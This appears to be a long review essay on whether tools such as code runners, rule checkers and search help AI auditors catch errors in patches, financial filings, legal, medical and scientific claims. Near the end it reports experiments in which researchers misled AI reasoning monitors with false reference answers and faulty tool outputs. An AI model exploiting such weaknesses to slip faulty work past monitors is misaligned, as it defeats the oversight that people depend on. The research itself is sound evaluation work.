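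Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong auditor catches 60% of errors without decisive evidence (c = 0.6). If it gets such evidence for half the errors (p = 0.5) and flags 95% of those (k = 0.95), its catch rate rises by 17.5 points. A weak auditor with c = 0.2 and k = 0.8 would gain 30 points from the same evidence, but only 12 if it had to write its own tests and p fell to 0.2 as a result.

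The first of these situations resembles the official-test experiment, where every reviewer received the same results. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, improved the most, with the gap between its catch rate and its false-alarm rate rising from −5 points to 98. GPT-4.1's gap rose from 7 to 100, but Qwen-2.5-72B, though much larger than Llama, reached only 44. Size didn't predict how well a reviewer did with either the notes or the test results. However, the six models come from different families and periods, so the comparison can't show the effect of size alone.

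Guo and colleagues also removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. With that information, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama's from 7% to 100%. Llama, the weaker model, gained more only because it started lower and both reached the maximum. Because the reviewers were given the answer, this test again measured whether they could use it.

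The results change when an auditor has to write its own checks. Two auditors that judge about equally well without a tool can then differ greatly in how well they use one. On PPE Correctness, with each answer scored separately, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equal without tools, but the code interpreter raised Gemini's score by 5 points and lowered Qwen's by 4. The difference was largest on instructions that a program can check, where Gemini rose from 63.9% to 73.5% and Qwen fell from 57.4% to 34.0%.

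A stronger auditor doesn't always gain from running code either. The interpreter lowered Gemini's scores on several other collections, and Xu and colleagues attribute some of those losses to Gemini calling the tool so often that it reached the limit before giving a verdict. The programming pairs that Findeis and colleagues tested can't settle the question, because the same tool procedure produced nearly all the verdicts for both their weak and strong baselines.

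After training, the self-taught 8-billion-parameter judge overtook Gemini with the same kind of tool. It reached 70.3% on PPE Correctness when each answer was scored separately, about three points above Gemini. A small auditor can therefore learn to write useful checks, at least for the kind of question it trained on. Nobody has yet tested this judge on patches like the ones GPT-5.4 wrote, where the hard part is thinking of the missing case.

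## Do rule checkers and record lookups help in auditing financial reports?

The hard part of the patch experiments was writing a good test. For company financial reports, many tests already exist, and a program can run them. In one large experiment, AI auditors with such a program solved up to 88% of the cases. Without it, the best score was 66% for auditors that could look up records and 15% for those with no tools. But the program did almost as well without an AI model, and the experiment included no correct filings, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

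### What makes a filing checkable

American public companies file their reports in XBRL, a format that attaches machine-readable tags to each figure. The tags give the accounting concept (such as inventory), the period, the unit, and any breakdown the figure belongs to, such as sales by region. The filing also contains a calculation tree, in which the company states which items make up each total and whether to add or subtract them.

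Suppose a company reports current assets of $102 million. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars:

| | Shortened statement | Calculation tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 40 | 40 |
| Receivables | 25 | 25 |
| Inventory | 20 | 20 |
| Prepaid expenses | not shown | 12 |
| Sum of the parts | 85 | 97 |
| Reported total | 102 | 102 |

A model reading the shortened statement finds a gap of 17 but can't tell whether it is an error, because the statement leaves out an item worth 12, so even a correct total of 97 would leave a gap. The tree lists the missing item, so a program can look up its value and find that 5 remains unexplained. The program still can't tell which figure is wrong, because the error could be in the total or in another figure, such as inventory entered as 20 instead of 25.

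Entering a number with the wrong sign is a different kind of error. The tree subtracts the cost of sales from revenue, so the company should enter the cost as a positive number. If revenue is 100 and the company enters a cost of 60 as −60, the tree gives a gross profit of 160 instead of 40. The printed page may still show "(60)", which looks normal to a reader.

XBRL US, a standards organisation, publishes free rules for finding such errors. Its Data Quality Committee approves the rules after public review. One rule flags negative values for concepts that shouldn't have them. Another, *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022), compares the reported values with the company's own calculation tree. A third, *Financial Statement Tables Dimensional Cross Check* (2021), covers totals and their breakdowns.

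Even a simple sum check can give the wrong result. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* explains that the older XBRL standard effectively requires rounded figures to add up exactly. Two items of 1.4 million make 2.8 million, but after rounding to whole millions the filing shows 1 + 1 = 3, and a strict check flags an error. The older standard also skips the check if the total or any of its parts appears twice in the filing, so it misses some real errors.

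### What models manage without tools

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, built test cases from violations detected with these rules in real filings. In the numerical task, a model reads part of a filing and gives both the value the company reported and the value it should have reported under the calculation rules. The best of 13 models, a small financial model called Fin-o1-14B, got 13.86% of the 332 cases right. For most models, 70–83% of the failures were calculation errors, where the model found the reported value but calculated the expected one incorrectly.

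Formatting accounts for part of the low scores. The models had only 512 output tokens, which left little room to work through the problem, and Fin-o1-14B often failed to return the two values in the required format. But newer models haven't done much better in this set-up. In a later test on 1,000 other violations, GPT-6.1-sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, got 15.2%.

Every case in the numerical task is a violation, so it can't measure false alarms. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, included correct statements as well. The main test has 43 clean statements from large American companies and 62 with one seeded error each. Fourteen models checked them using a list of accounting relationships, and none had a calculator or could run code:

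| Auditor | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% |
| 15 fixed rules, no model | 52% | 0% |

Seven of the models flagged every statement. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes, but some seeded errors were easy to spot because they had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded those figures, Claude Sonnet 4's catch rate fell to 79%, and it still raised no false alarms.

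Most of the false alarms came from overlooking omitted items, not from bad arithmetic. GPT-4.1 correctly added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The shortened statement left out other current assets. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were of this general kind. The prompt encouraged the mistake with a question about whether those three items equal total current assets. Panda wrote a version of the prompt with a warning about missing items but hasn't yet compared the models on it.

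Panda argues that a calculator wouldn't help, since it would only confirm the gap. That seems right, although the experiment didn't test it. A calculation tree might help much more, because it lists the items that belong in the total.

Fixed rules run into the same problem if they ignore missing items. Of the 1,942 seeded errors in the full collection, 15 rules caught 52.8%, with no false alarms. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. The lack of false alarms with 15 rules also makes them look more reliable than they are, because Panda built the clean statements to satisfy the 15 relationships those rules check.

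### How AuditFlow runs an audit

In *AuditFlow*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) gave auditors the tagged filing, the official accounting concepts and programs that apply three of the published rules. Each case names a concept and a period. The system has to decide whether the reported figure breaks a rule and give both the reported and expected values.

1. A program links the filing's figures to the accounting concepts and calculation trees that govern them.
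2. A compliance auditor starts from the rules. It can look up concepts, trees, applicable rules and reported figures, and it can run three checkers, for signs, sums and breakdowns. The checkers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result.
3. A forensic auditor starts from the figures. It has the same tools plus nine more, which compare periods, look for implausible magnitudes and check units, among other things.
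4. The system refuses either auditor's verdict until all three checkers have run. The forensic auditor must also have looked up the figure's history. An auditor that tries to stop early gets a list of the tools it still has to call.
5. If the two disagree, a senior auditor without tools reads their reports and sends them back with feedback, up to three times.
6. A formula combines the two reports into a verdict.

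The formula divides each report's weight between "violation", "consistent" and "unresolved". For a report of a sign or sum violation, it assigns 0.95 to "violation" and 0.05 to "unresolved". For a report that the figure was found with no violation, it assigns 0.85 to "consistent" and 0.15 to "unresolved". If the two auditors submit one of each, "violation" scores 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425 and "consistent" scores 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425, so the verdict is a violation.

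A breakdown violation gets less weight, with 0.70 on "violation" and 0.30 on "unresolved". It loses to the same clean report, 0.105 to 0.255, so an auditor is overruled if it is the only one to report such a violation.

The required tool calls are also a weaker safeguard than they appear. The system confirms that each checker ran, but not that it produced a conclusive result. The sum checker skips any total with a missing part and can still return "ok". An auditor that uses up its 20 steps can also submit a report without having run every required check.

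### Results with and without the tools

The first version of the paper used 67 cases. With GPT-5.5, AuditFlow got 55 right (82.09%). Without the deterministic checkers, it got 12 right (17.91%), and more than a third of its outputs were invalid.

The revised paper has 1,000 violations from 548 filings. The percentages below count cases where both values were exactly right:

| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6.1-sol | Qwen3.6-27B |
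| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole filing, no tools | 1.7 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Selected parts of the filing, no tools | 7.8 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| Related records retrieved for the model | 46.8 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| Herculean workflow | 65.9 | 66.2 | 37.7 |
| One agent with AuditFlow's tools | 68.6 | 69.1 | 66.3 |
| Full AuditFlow | 87.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |

Record lookups help a lot even without a rule checker. When the system retrieved the figures and concepts connected to the figure being checked, GPT-6.1-sol's score rose from 15.2% to 49.6%. Most of its remaining failures were wrong expected values. The workflow in *Herculean* (2026) did even better. That benchmark's tools let an agent retrieve filing evidence, but the agent has to work out how to verify the figure.

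The gap between the single agent and full AuditFlow only partly reflects auditing skill. With Sonnet, 15.5 of the 19.1 points come from outputs that didn't have the required structure.

Wang, Ai and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using 300 of the cases:

| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6.1-sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full AuditFlow | 88.67% | 83.33% |
| Compliance auditor only | 88.33% | 78.67% |
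| Forensic auditor only | 69.67% | 70.67% |
| No required tool calls | 88.67% | 80.00% |
| No formula for combining reports | 88.67% | 80.67% |

The required calls and the formula made no difference for Sonnet, and the second auditor added one correct case. GPT-6.1-sol benefited somewhat from all three. The forensic auditor did much worse alone than the compliance auditor, although it had all the same tools and nine more. The two also had different instructions, so the extra tools may not be why it did worse.

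### Auditors that can write their own checks

The no-tool results in the main table are a weak baseline because many of those outputs were malformed. Sonnet failed the format check in 87.4% of cases when it had the whole filing in its prompt. A separate test of four coding agents makes a fairer comparison. Each agent received the filing, the question and descriptions of the three rules, and could write its own code. Each ran on 100 structurally difficult cases, with and without AuditFlow's tools.

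Without the tools, the agents got between 76 and 85 cases right. With them, each agent got 8 to 12 more right. Codex with GPT-6 Astra went from 85 to 93, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 from 83 to 91. No agent solved any of the seven breakdown cases with or without the tools, so Codex with the tools must have solved all the others.

A strong model that can run code therefore writes most of these checks itself when given the rules. Purpose-built checkers still helped, but by far less than the 70 or 80 points one might infer from the main table.

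### How much of the gain belongs to the auditor?

The revised paper includes a version of the system with no language model, which only runs the checkers on the named figure. It got 86.7% of the 1,000 cases right. Adding Sonnet raised the score to 87.7%, or ten more cases, and adding GPT-4o instead raised it by three cases. A large Qwen model made no difference, and the other three models lowered the score, the worst of them to 78.0%.

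The test leaves the auditor little to do. Each case names the concept and the period, so the auditor doesn't have to search a long filing for the suspicious figure. The labels came from the official rule engine, so a complete copy of that engine should identify every violation without a model. Similarly, a script could have read off the official test results in the patch study.

Auditors contributed more when the checker was incomplete. An earlier sign checker left out many concepts that can legitimately be negative and missed 274 of the 1,000 violations. The researchers tried this limited checker and the expanded one on 300 cases. In one condition the checker's result was final, and in the other the auditor could add violations that the checker had missed:

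| Model | Limited, checker final | Limited, auditor may add | Expanded, checker final | Expanded, auditor may add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.67% | 84.33% | 86.67% | 88.67% |
| GPT-4o | 62.67% | 73.67% | 86.67% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.33% | 59.67% | 80.00% | 77.67% |

With the limited checker, Sonnet got 44 more of the 300 cases right by using its own judgment, while Qwen got 26 fewer right by using its own. Once the checker covered more concepts, a good auditor could add much less. Real filings contain many problems that nobody has written a rule for, so the limited checker may be closer to ordinary use.

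But these gains were measured on 1,000 cases that are all known violations. Sonnet's 94.6% accuracy is therefore a catch rate, and the test can't provide a false-alarm rate. An auditor that objected to every negative figure and reversed its sign could do very well on the sign cases, which make up 58% of the test. On correct filings, it would wrongly flag items that should be negative, such as an accumulated deficit.

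Wang, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the expanded sign checker carries the same risk. The sum checker flags any difference above 0.01 without accounting for how the company rounded its figures, so it would probably flag some correct totals too. In FinVerBench, doubling the number of rules raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A user would need to run AuditFlow on correct filings before relying on its verdicts.

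### Errors that consistency rules can't reach

Suppose a company invents a $10 million sale on credit. It adds $10 million to both revenue and receivables, then carries the change through to profit, retained earnings and total assets. Every total still adds up and every sign is right, so all three checkers pass the filing. Panda notes that real fraud typically involves coordinated changes like these, whereas FinVerBench changes one number at a time.

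AuditFlow's other tools don't solve this, because they all work from the filing and the official accounting concepts. The history tool, for example, reads the earlier periods reported in the same document. A sudden jump in receivables might make the forensic auditor suspicious, but the auditor would need outside evidence, such as bank records or confirmation from the customer, to show that the sale never happened.

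The company also writes the calculation tree that the sum check relies on. If the company leaves a debt out of both the tree and total liabilities, the parts still add up to the total. If it declares no parts for a total, there is nothing to add up. XBRL US has a separate rule that flags balance-sheet totals with no declared parts.

Looking up a filing is more decisive when the answer being audited is about that filing. If an analyst's brief gives revenue as $50 million and the filing lists $40 million, the lookup shows that the brief misreports the filing, though the auditor still can't tell whether the company really earned the money.

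## Does tool access help in medicine, science and law?

Few studies in these fields compare the same auditor with and without tools, and the two clearest comparisons had opposite results. A checker of legal and clinical claims made fewer serious errors when it could consult authoritative rules, but GPT-4o did worse at judging claims about American court rulings when it could search the web. Most of the other audits found many real errors but didn't test the auditor without tools, so they don't show how many of those errors it would have found anyway.

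### Legal claims with and without search

In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o on claims about US Supreme Court rulings. GPT-4o judged the claims once from memory and once with unrestricted web search. Both runs used the same prompt, which makes the no-tool baseline well controlled.

Of the 500 test claims, 280 are true, 177 are false and 43 rely on a ruling that the court later overruled. Each claim states a legal principle in everyday language, without names or dates. A model wrote the true claims from expert summaries of the cases and wrote plausible false versions of them, so most of the errors were planted deliberately. Two people checked the test set, and an attorney who reviewed 50 claims found nothing wrong with them.

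GPT-4o did worse with search. Putta and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the searches often returned cases only loosely related to the claim. The right ruling is hard to find when its wording differs from the claim's. For example, the claim that the Supreme Court banned school prayer may refer to a ruling on whether state officials can compose a prayer.

Search had greatly helped GPT-4o with political claims, but it could often find published fact-checks of those claims. Nobody had published verdicts on the legal claims, so GPT-4o had to find and interpret the ruling. It may also have used the search tool badly, since Findeis and colleagues saw no gain when GPT-4o had tools but no fixed procedure. GPT-4o also probably learned a lot about Supreme Court cases in training, because people discuss them widely. Search might help more with obscure rulings or recent statutes.

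*CLAIMGATE* (2026) also has a no-tool baseline. Its checker checks legal and clinical claims in live speech against a limited collection of authoritative sources and labels each one as supported, contradicted or not covered. On 141 claims held back for testing, the model made 20 serious errors without the retrieved rules, and the full system made 5.

Retrieval may not explain all of that drop, because the full system also treats a wrong verdict as worse than no verdict and may have left more claims unjudged. To isolate the effect of retrieval, we would need both versions to be equally cautious.

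These results may mean that a small authoritative collection helps and the open web doesn't. But the two studies used different systems, claims and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Does the case exist, and does it support the claim?

A legal citation can fail in several ways, and each needs a different check. The case may not exist, which an auditor can check with hardly any interpretation by searching a complete case database. If the case does exist, it may not support the claim, so the auditor has to read the ruling.

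Even a real case that supports the claim may no longer be good law. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the Supreme Court held that states didn't always have to provide a lawyer for a poor defendant charged with a serious crime. An answer that cites *Betts* for that rule describes the case accurately but is wrong today, because the court overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963).

CaseFacts tests whether a system can tell if rulings support a claim and still apply. Its main score counts a correct verdict only if the system also finds at least half of the relevant cases in its top five results, which keeps lucky guesses from counting. But the claims don't name any cases, so the test can't show whether an auditor would spot an invented one. The CLAIMGATE result doesn't show this either, because its labels apply to claims, not citations.

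The closest evidence comes from the FacTool test on scientific citations, where a Google Scholar lookup kept GPT-4 from accepting any invented ones. A case database should help a legal auditor similarly, since an invented case name can look real. The auditor would still need to check whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a chemistry course in which pre-health students look up every citation from a chatbot in PubMed or on the publisher's site. They record whether the paper exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. A chatbot can easily cite a real paper for a claim the paper never makes, and an auditor that only checks whether the paper exists would accept the citation.

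### Choosing among medical answers

In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search a medical collection while checking another model's reasoning. These auditors can search several times before deciding whether the reasoning contains an error. As with TIR-Judge, training rewards verdicts that match the label.

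The headline gains of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on the harder MedXpertQA measure improvement in a separate model's final answers, not the share of errors the auditor caught. That model, which has 7 billion parameters, wrote up to 32 solutions to each question, and the auditor's verdicts helped decide a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues then compared the chosen answers with those of the same model working alone. The gains are relative, so a 23.5% gain would raise a score from 50% to about 62%.

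The full system has many attempts to choose from, a trained auditor and a search tool, while the model on its own has none of these, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search tool. The relevant baseline would be the same auditor, trained the same way but without search.

### Checking cancer database entries against papers

CIViC is a public database of findings about cancer mutations. Each entry links a mutation and a disease, and often a treatment, to a paper that reports the evidence. Anyone can submit an entry, but only a small team of editors can approve it, so reviewing has become the bottleneck. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor built to help the editors. The study does not include a baseline without retrieval for comparison.

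The auditor splits the cited paper into short passages and picks the five most relevant to the entry. A language model then classifies these passages as supporting the entry, contradicting it or containing too little information to tell. The search is fairly easy because the entry names the paper. The researchers checked 75 searches by hand and found that 70 had succeeded.

Reading the passages was harder. A small Llama model the researchers trained for the task gave the right label up to 85% of the time, while larger and proprietary models reached at most 59% with retrieved passages. The small model was trained on thousands of examples built in the same way as the test, including many seeded errors, so its lead might be smaller on another database.

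Reisle and colleagues then ran the auditor on 1,431 real entries. It judged each entry three times and flagged it if any of the verdicts disagreed with the entry, which produced 278 flags. The researchers also reviewed a random sample of 90 entries by hand:

| | Error | No error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 73 | 76 |

The auditor caught four of the seven errors (57%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 83 correct entries (12%). The researchers could estimate the catch rate only because they also reviewed entries that the auditor had passed, where they found the three errors it missed.

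The paper concludes that editors could find more than half of all errors by reviewing less than a fifth of the entries. That is plausible, but it rests on only seven errors, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%.

An expert also reviewed all 278 flags. The full text or the relevant data was missing for 33 of them, which left 245. Of these, 91 (37%) needed action or had already received it, including 25 that CIViC had already rejected. Most of the other 66 fell into three groups:

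- 29 had the wrong level of detail, such as "breast cancer" when the paper described breast ductal carcinoma.
- 17 needed a type of record that CIViC introduced only in 2023.
- 16 were ordinary human mistakes, such as naming the wrong disease or a treatment that the paper hadn't tested.

The auditor's usefulness therefore depends on what counts as an error. An editor who wants to keep the database up to date would value all 66, while someone looking for entries that could mislead a doctor might care mainly about the 16.

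The auditor probably needed the passages. Each entry reports what one paper found, and a model is unlikely to remember thousands of papers in that much detail. Even searching abstracts would often not be enough, because 61% of the clinically relevant claims in CIViC depend on results or tables that the abstracts leave out. A model can sometimes spot an implausible combination of drug and disease from memory, but measuring how often would require a baseline without the passages.

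### Unsupported judgments in 97 trial reports

*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) audited model-written judgments about 97 randomised clinical trials. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 had assessed each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the results. Human reviewers had already assessed the same trials for a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical evidence.

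For each judgment, a keyword search picked five passages from the trial report. GPT-5 then decided whether the passages supported the judgment, contradicted it, didn't address it or couldn't settle it because it was out of scope. The study has no baseline without retrieval.

The auditor found support for only 60–65% of the judgments, depending on which model had written them. Liang and colleagues count most of the rest as hallucinations, but many of those judgments matched the human reviewers. The figures below are for GPT-5's judgments. The agreement column merges similar grades, and the support column follows from the published gaps between the two rates:

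| Source of possible bias | Agreed with human reviewers | Supported by the passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomisation | 98% | 81% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 94% | 60% |
| Missing outcome data | 81% | 57% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 80% | 67% |
| Selective reporting | 95% | 62% |
| Overall conclusion | 100% | 63% |

GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers on every overall conclusion, yet the auditor found no support for 37% of them. A user who took "unsupported" to mean "wrong" would get a false alarm in every one of those cases. One likely reason is that an overall risk of bias is inferred from many details, and trial reports don't normally include it. The auditor also looked at the model's explanation, so some of the unsupported cases may be correct conclusions with invented reasons, which a user would want to know about.

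The support rate also rose substantially when the search returned three passages instead of one, and again when it returned five. Some statements counted as "hallucinations" must therefore have had evidence elsewhere in the report. When GPT-3.5 was the auditor, it labelled many more judgments "out of scope".

The auditor seems to respond to the quality of the judgments. When the researchers had GPT-5 write them with minimal reasoning, agreement with the reviewers fell from 89.5% to 77.7%, and the support rate fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. But the lower support rate doesn't show that the auditor flagged the judgments that were wrong. GPT-5 was also checking its own work in a third of the comparison, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge could bias the results.

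### A health answer with nothing false in it

In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, check GPT-4o's answer to a question from an imagined patient. She was 23, thought she might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

Three pharmacists identified 16 claims in the answer and rated 13 true and 3 mostly true. Each model found 13 claims and rated all of them true. Ryan and colleagues report 86% agreement with the pharmacists, but the answer contained no false claims, so the test could not measure how often the models catch them.

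The answer's real weaknesses were in urgency and emphasis. It told the patient in one place to stop taking isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, and in another to stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop immediately. A separate prompt asking for contradictions did not reveal this one. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid. A tool that checks claims one at a time could easily miss such problems, because each claim can be roughly true while the advice as a whole is unsafe.

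In a second test, the models checked 20 short clinical statements, half of them false. Both caught all ten false ones. GPT-4o rejected no true statements, and OpenBioLLM rejected one, which said that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month.

Ryan and colleagues didn't compare auditors with and without tools. They don't say whether either model could search, though their main prompt asked for the domains of "pertinent search results". OpenBioLLM, which they ran themselves on Google's cloud service, probably worked from memory. If so, a model without tools caught every error, and these statements were too easy to show any benefit from tools.

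### Errors in an exam's answer key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions for testing advanced models. Later in 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited some of the official answers using its search agent, Crow, and independent experts. The audit covered the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025).

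Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a similar share of wrong or misleading answers. The exam's makers later did their own check and put the error rate at 18%, so the exact share is uncertain.

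The 30% combines the work of the agent and the experts, so it isn't the agent's catch rate, and it doesn't show how many of the agent's objections the experts rejected. The study also had no baseline without search. Experts with ordinary library access might have found the same errors more slowly, and a strong model might have doubted some of the answers from memory.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely read 99 physics questions from the same exam and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically impossible. They were preparing an experiment on AI monitors that check written reasoning. The experiment gave the monitors no search or code tools, so the 16 errors are not evidence about tool use by an AI auditor.

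The way the exam's makers chose questions may help explain why so many answers in the key are wrong. They wanted questions that advanced models would fail, and a model's correct answer is marked as a failure when the key is wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer key. Models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly, and the makers discard those, leaving 190 sound questions. The 50 faulty ones also remain, because models will rarely match a wrong key. The filtering alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

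### A textbook audit without search

Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues ran an AI auditor over a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook in *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The auditor reported 56 possible errors. An expert confirmed 35 of them, a precision of 62.5%, and judged 13 of the other reports debatable and 8 plainly wrong.

All 18 reported syntax errors were real. Of the 18 reported contradictions, 8 were confirmed, 5 were debatable and 5 were wrong. One confirmed error was a routine that checked whether a number was both below 2 and above 10, which is impossible. Another was a false definition of a perfect number.

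The auditor had web search only for humanities subjects, so it found these errors without searching. Cristescu and colleagues assumed that a model's own knowledge was enough for technical material. The 62.5% is therefore closer to a no-tool baseline than to evidence for tools, and there is no matching run with tools. A compiler couldn't have improved the precision on syntax, which was already perfect, but it might have found syntax errors that the auditor missed. Nobody searched the rest of the book for missed errors, so the catch rate is unknown.

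The researchers used web search on a history textbook, but no expert checked the findings. Some were obvious misspellings, such as "Exon Vald" for the oil tanker Exxon Valdez. A model could probably correct that from memory, so the example doesn't show that the search was needed.

### What an audit without a baseline can show

An audit like this can show that errors exist and that an auditor flagged them. If experts review the flags, it can also measure precision, and if they also review a random sample of unflagged answers, it can measure the catch rate. The CIViC study did both. But measuring how much search helped requires knowing what the same auditor would find without it. If an auditor finds 40 errors with search, the search made a large difference if the auditor would have found 10 without it, and almost none if it would have found 38.

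A second look may also account for part of an apparent gain from tools. In a small pilot, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT five chemistry reports, each with an intended error. It caught three when she asked it to evaluate the results. It caught the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what or adding any scientific evidence. Five errors are too few to estimate a rate, but if she had turned on a search tool for the second attempt, readers might have attributed the improvement to the tool. The baseline without tools therefore needs the same hints.

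Auditors that check one claim at a time need another control, because a claim can lose its context when separated from the answer. *MedSNIP* (2026) describes a way to test this in medicine. An auditor checks each claim on its own, and then with the original question and answer. A further version can search the web and PubMed. Mistakes fixed by seeing the full answer came from missing context, and mistakes fixed only by searching came from missing facts.

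### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a study with a good baseline will mismeasure the effect of tools if its labels are wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers and the official key is wrong for 16 of them. In this invented example, the model's answers to those 16 questions are all correct, but the key marks them wrong. Another 30 answers really are wrong:

| | Without tools | With tools |
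| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged (of 30) | 15 | 30 |
| Correct answers flagged, of those the key marks wrong (of 16) | 4 | 0 |
| True catch rate | 50% | 100% |
| Catch rate according to the key (of 46) | 41% | 65% |

Tools raise the auditor's true catch rate by 50 percentage points, but a researcher who trusts the answer key would report a gain of 24. With tools, the auditor judges all 46 answers correctly, yet when scored against the key it appears to miss a third of the errors. An auditor can also be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm when it catches an error that appears in both the answer and the key.

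Some questions don't have a single correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues removed a question about metal fatigue because the result depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. An auditor that looked this up could find good sources for either number.

Wrong answer keys do more harm when the auditor can see them. Yeadon and colleagues had eight monitors check 237 solutions to 79 of the physics questions, using corrected answers where the official ones were wrong. Seeing the correct answer raised the monitors' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but flagging every solution whose final answer differed from the key would have scored 0.888. There was no evidence that seeing the answer helped on the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

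The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answers presented as correct. When the false answer matched the one in a faulty solution, the share of such solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had pinpointed the first error without seeing an answer. When shown the false answer, the same monitor passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

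False answers also misled stronger monitors. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the faulty solutions when it was given no answer, but only 27% when it was given a false answer that matched the solution's. When a false answer conflicted with a sound solution, the monitors flagged many more sound solutions, and in 83% of the new flags they attributed the supposed error to a particular step in the reasoning. An expert might mistake such an explanation for a real diagnosis.

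Researchers can use a search agent to clean up an answer key, as FutureHouse did when it released a smaller, vetted set of the exam's questions. But if the cleaned set is later used to test an auditor with search, that auditor will tend to find the same papers as the agent that helped vet the labels, and will agree with the labels partly for that reason. If both rely on a paper that is wrong, the test will count their shared mistake as a success. Independent experts would need to check at least the questions on which the auditors with and without search disagree.

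## Can a tool mislead the auditor?

Researchers supplied the false answers that misled the physics monitors, but a tool can also mislead an auditor. It can return a false result, such as when a generated test fails a correct program. It can return something true but irrelevant, such as a drug's adult dose when the patient is a child. A search can also return a poor source that looks sound, such as a marketing page that gives an outdated dose in clinical language. In each case, the auditor can do worse than it would have from memory, even if it reads the output correctly.

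Most of the experiments on this problem tested models that answer questions, and an auditor's position differs in ways that matter.

### A correct dose, rejected

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 44 pounds, and the answer is 300 mg. That is correct at 15 mg per kilogram, because 44 pounds is 20 kilograms. The auditor checks the arithmetic but doesn't convert the weight to kilograms, so it enters 44 × 15 and gets 660 mg from the calculator. The auditor has an exact figure from a reliable tool, more than twice the dose in the answer, and it flags the answer as wrong.

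The same slip is more dangerous if the writer also forgot to convert and the answer says 660 mg. The calculator's result then matches the answer, so an overdose appears to be correct.

The multiplication is correct in both cases, but it applies to a child who weighs 44 kilograms. Repeating it, even on a second calculator, would give 660 again. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to start again from the parent's question or use a calculator that requires a unit with every number.

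Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, distinguish errors in the input a model gives a tool from errors in the tool itself. They point out that malformed input usually produces an error message, while well-formed input with the wrong content doesn't. The input in the dose example is well-formed but has the wrong content, so nothing warns the auditor.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* covers errors in the tool itself. Sun and colleagues wrote 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and altered the calculator's results by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Five models first had to answer the problems with this calculator. They often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it, and accuracy fell up to 47% below the best result without a calculator.

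In a second task, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was wrong in 300 cases and correct in another 300. This is close to auditing, although the models were checking a tool rather than somebody's answer. The researchers also tried adding a warning that the tool can give incorrect answers and that the model should verify them. These are percentages correct when the models reasoned step by step:

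| Model | Answering, no warning | Answering, warning | Accept or reject, no warning | Accept or reject, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 70 | 67 |
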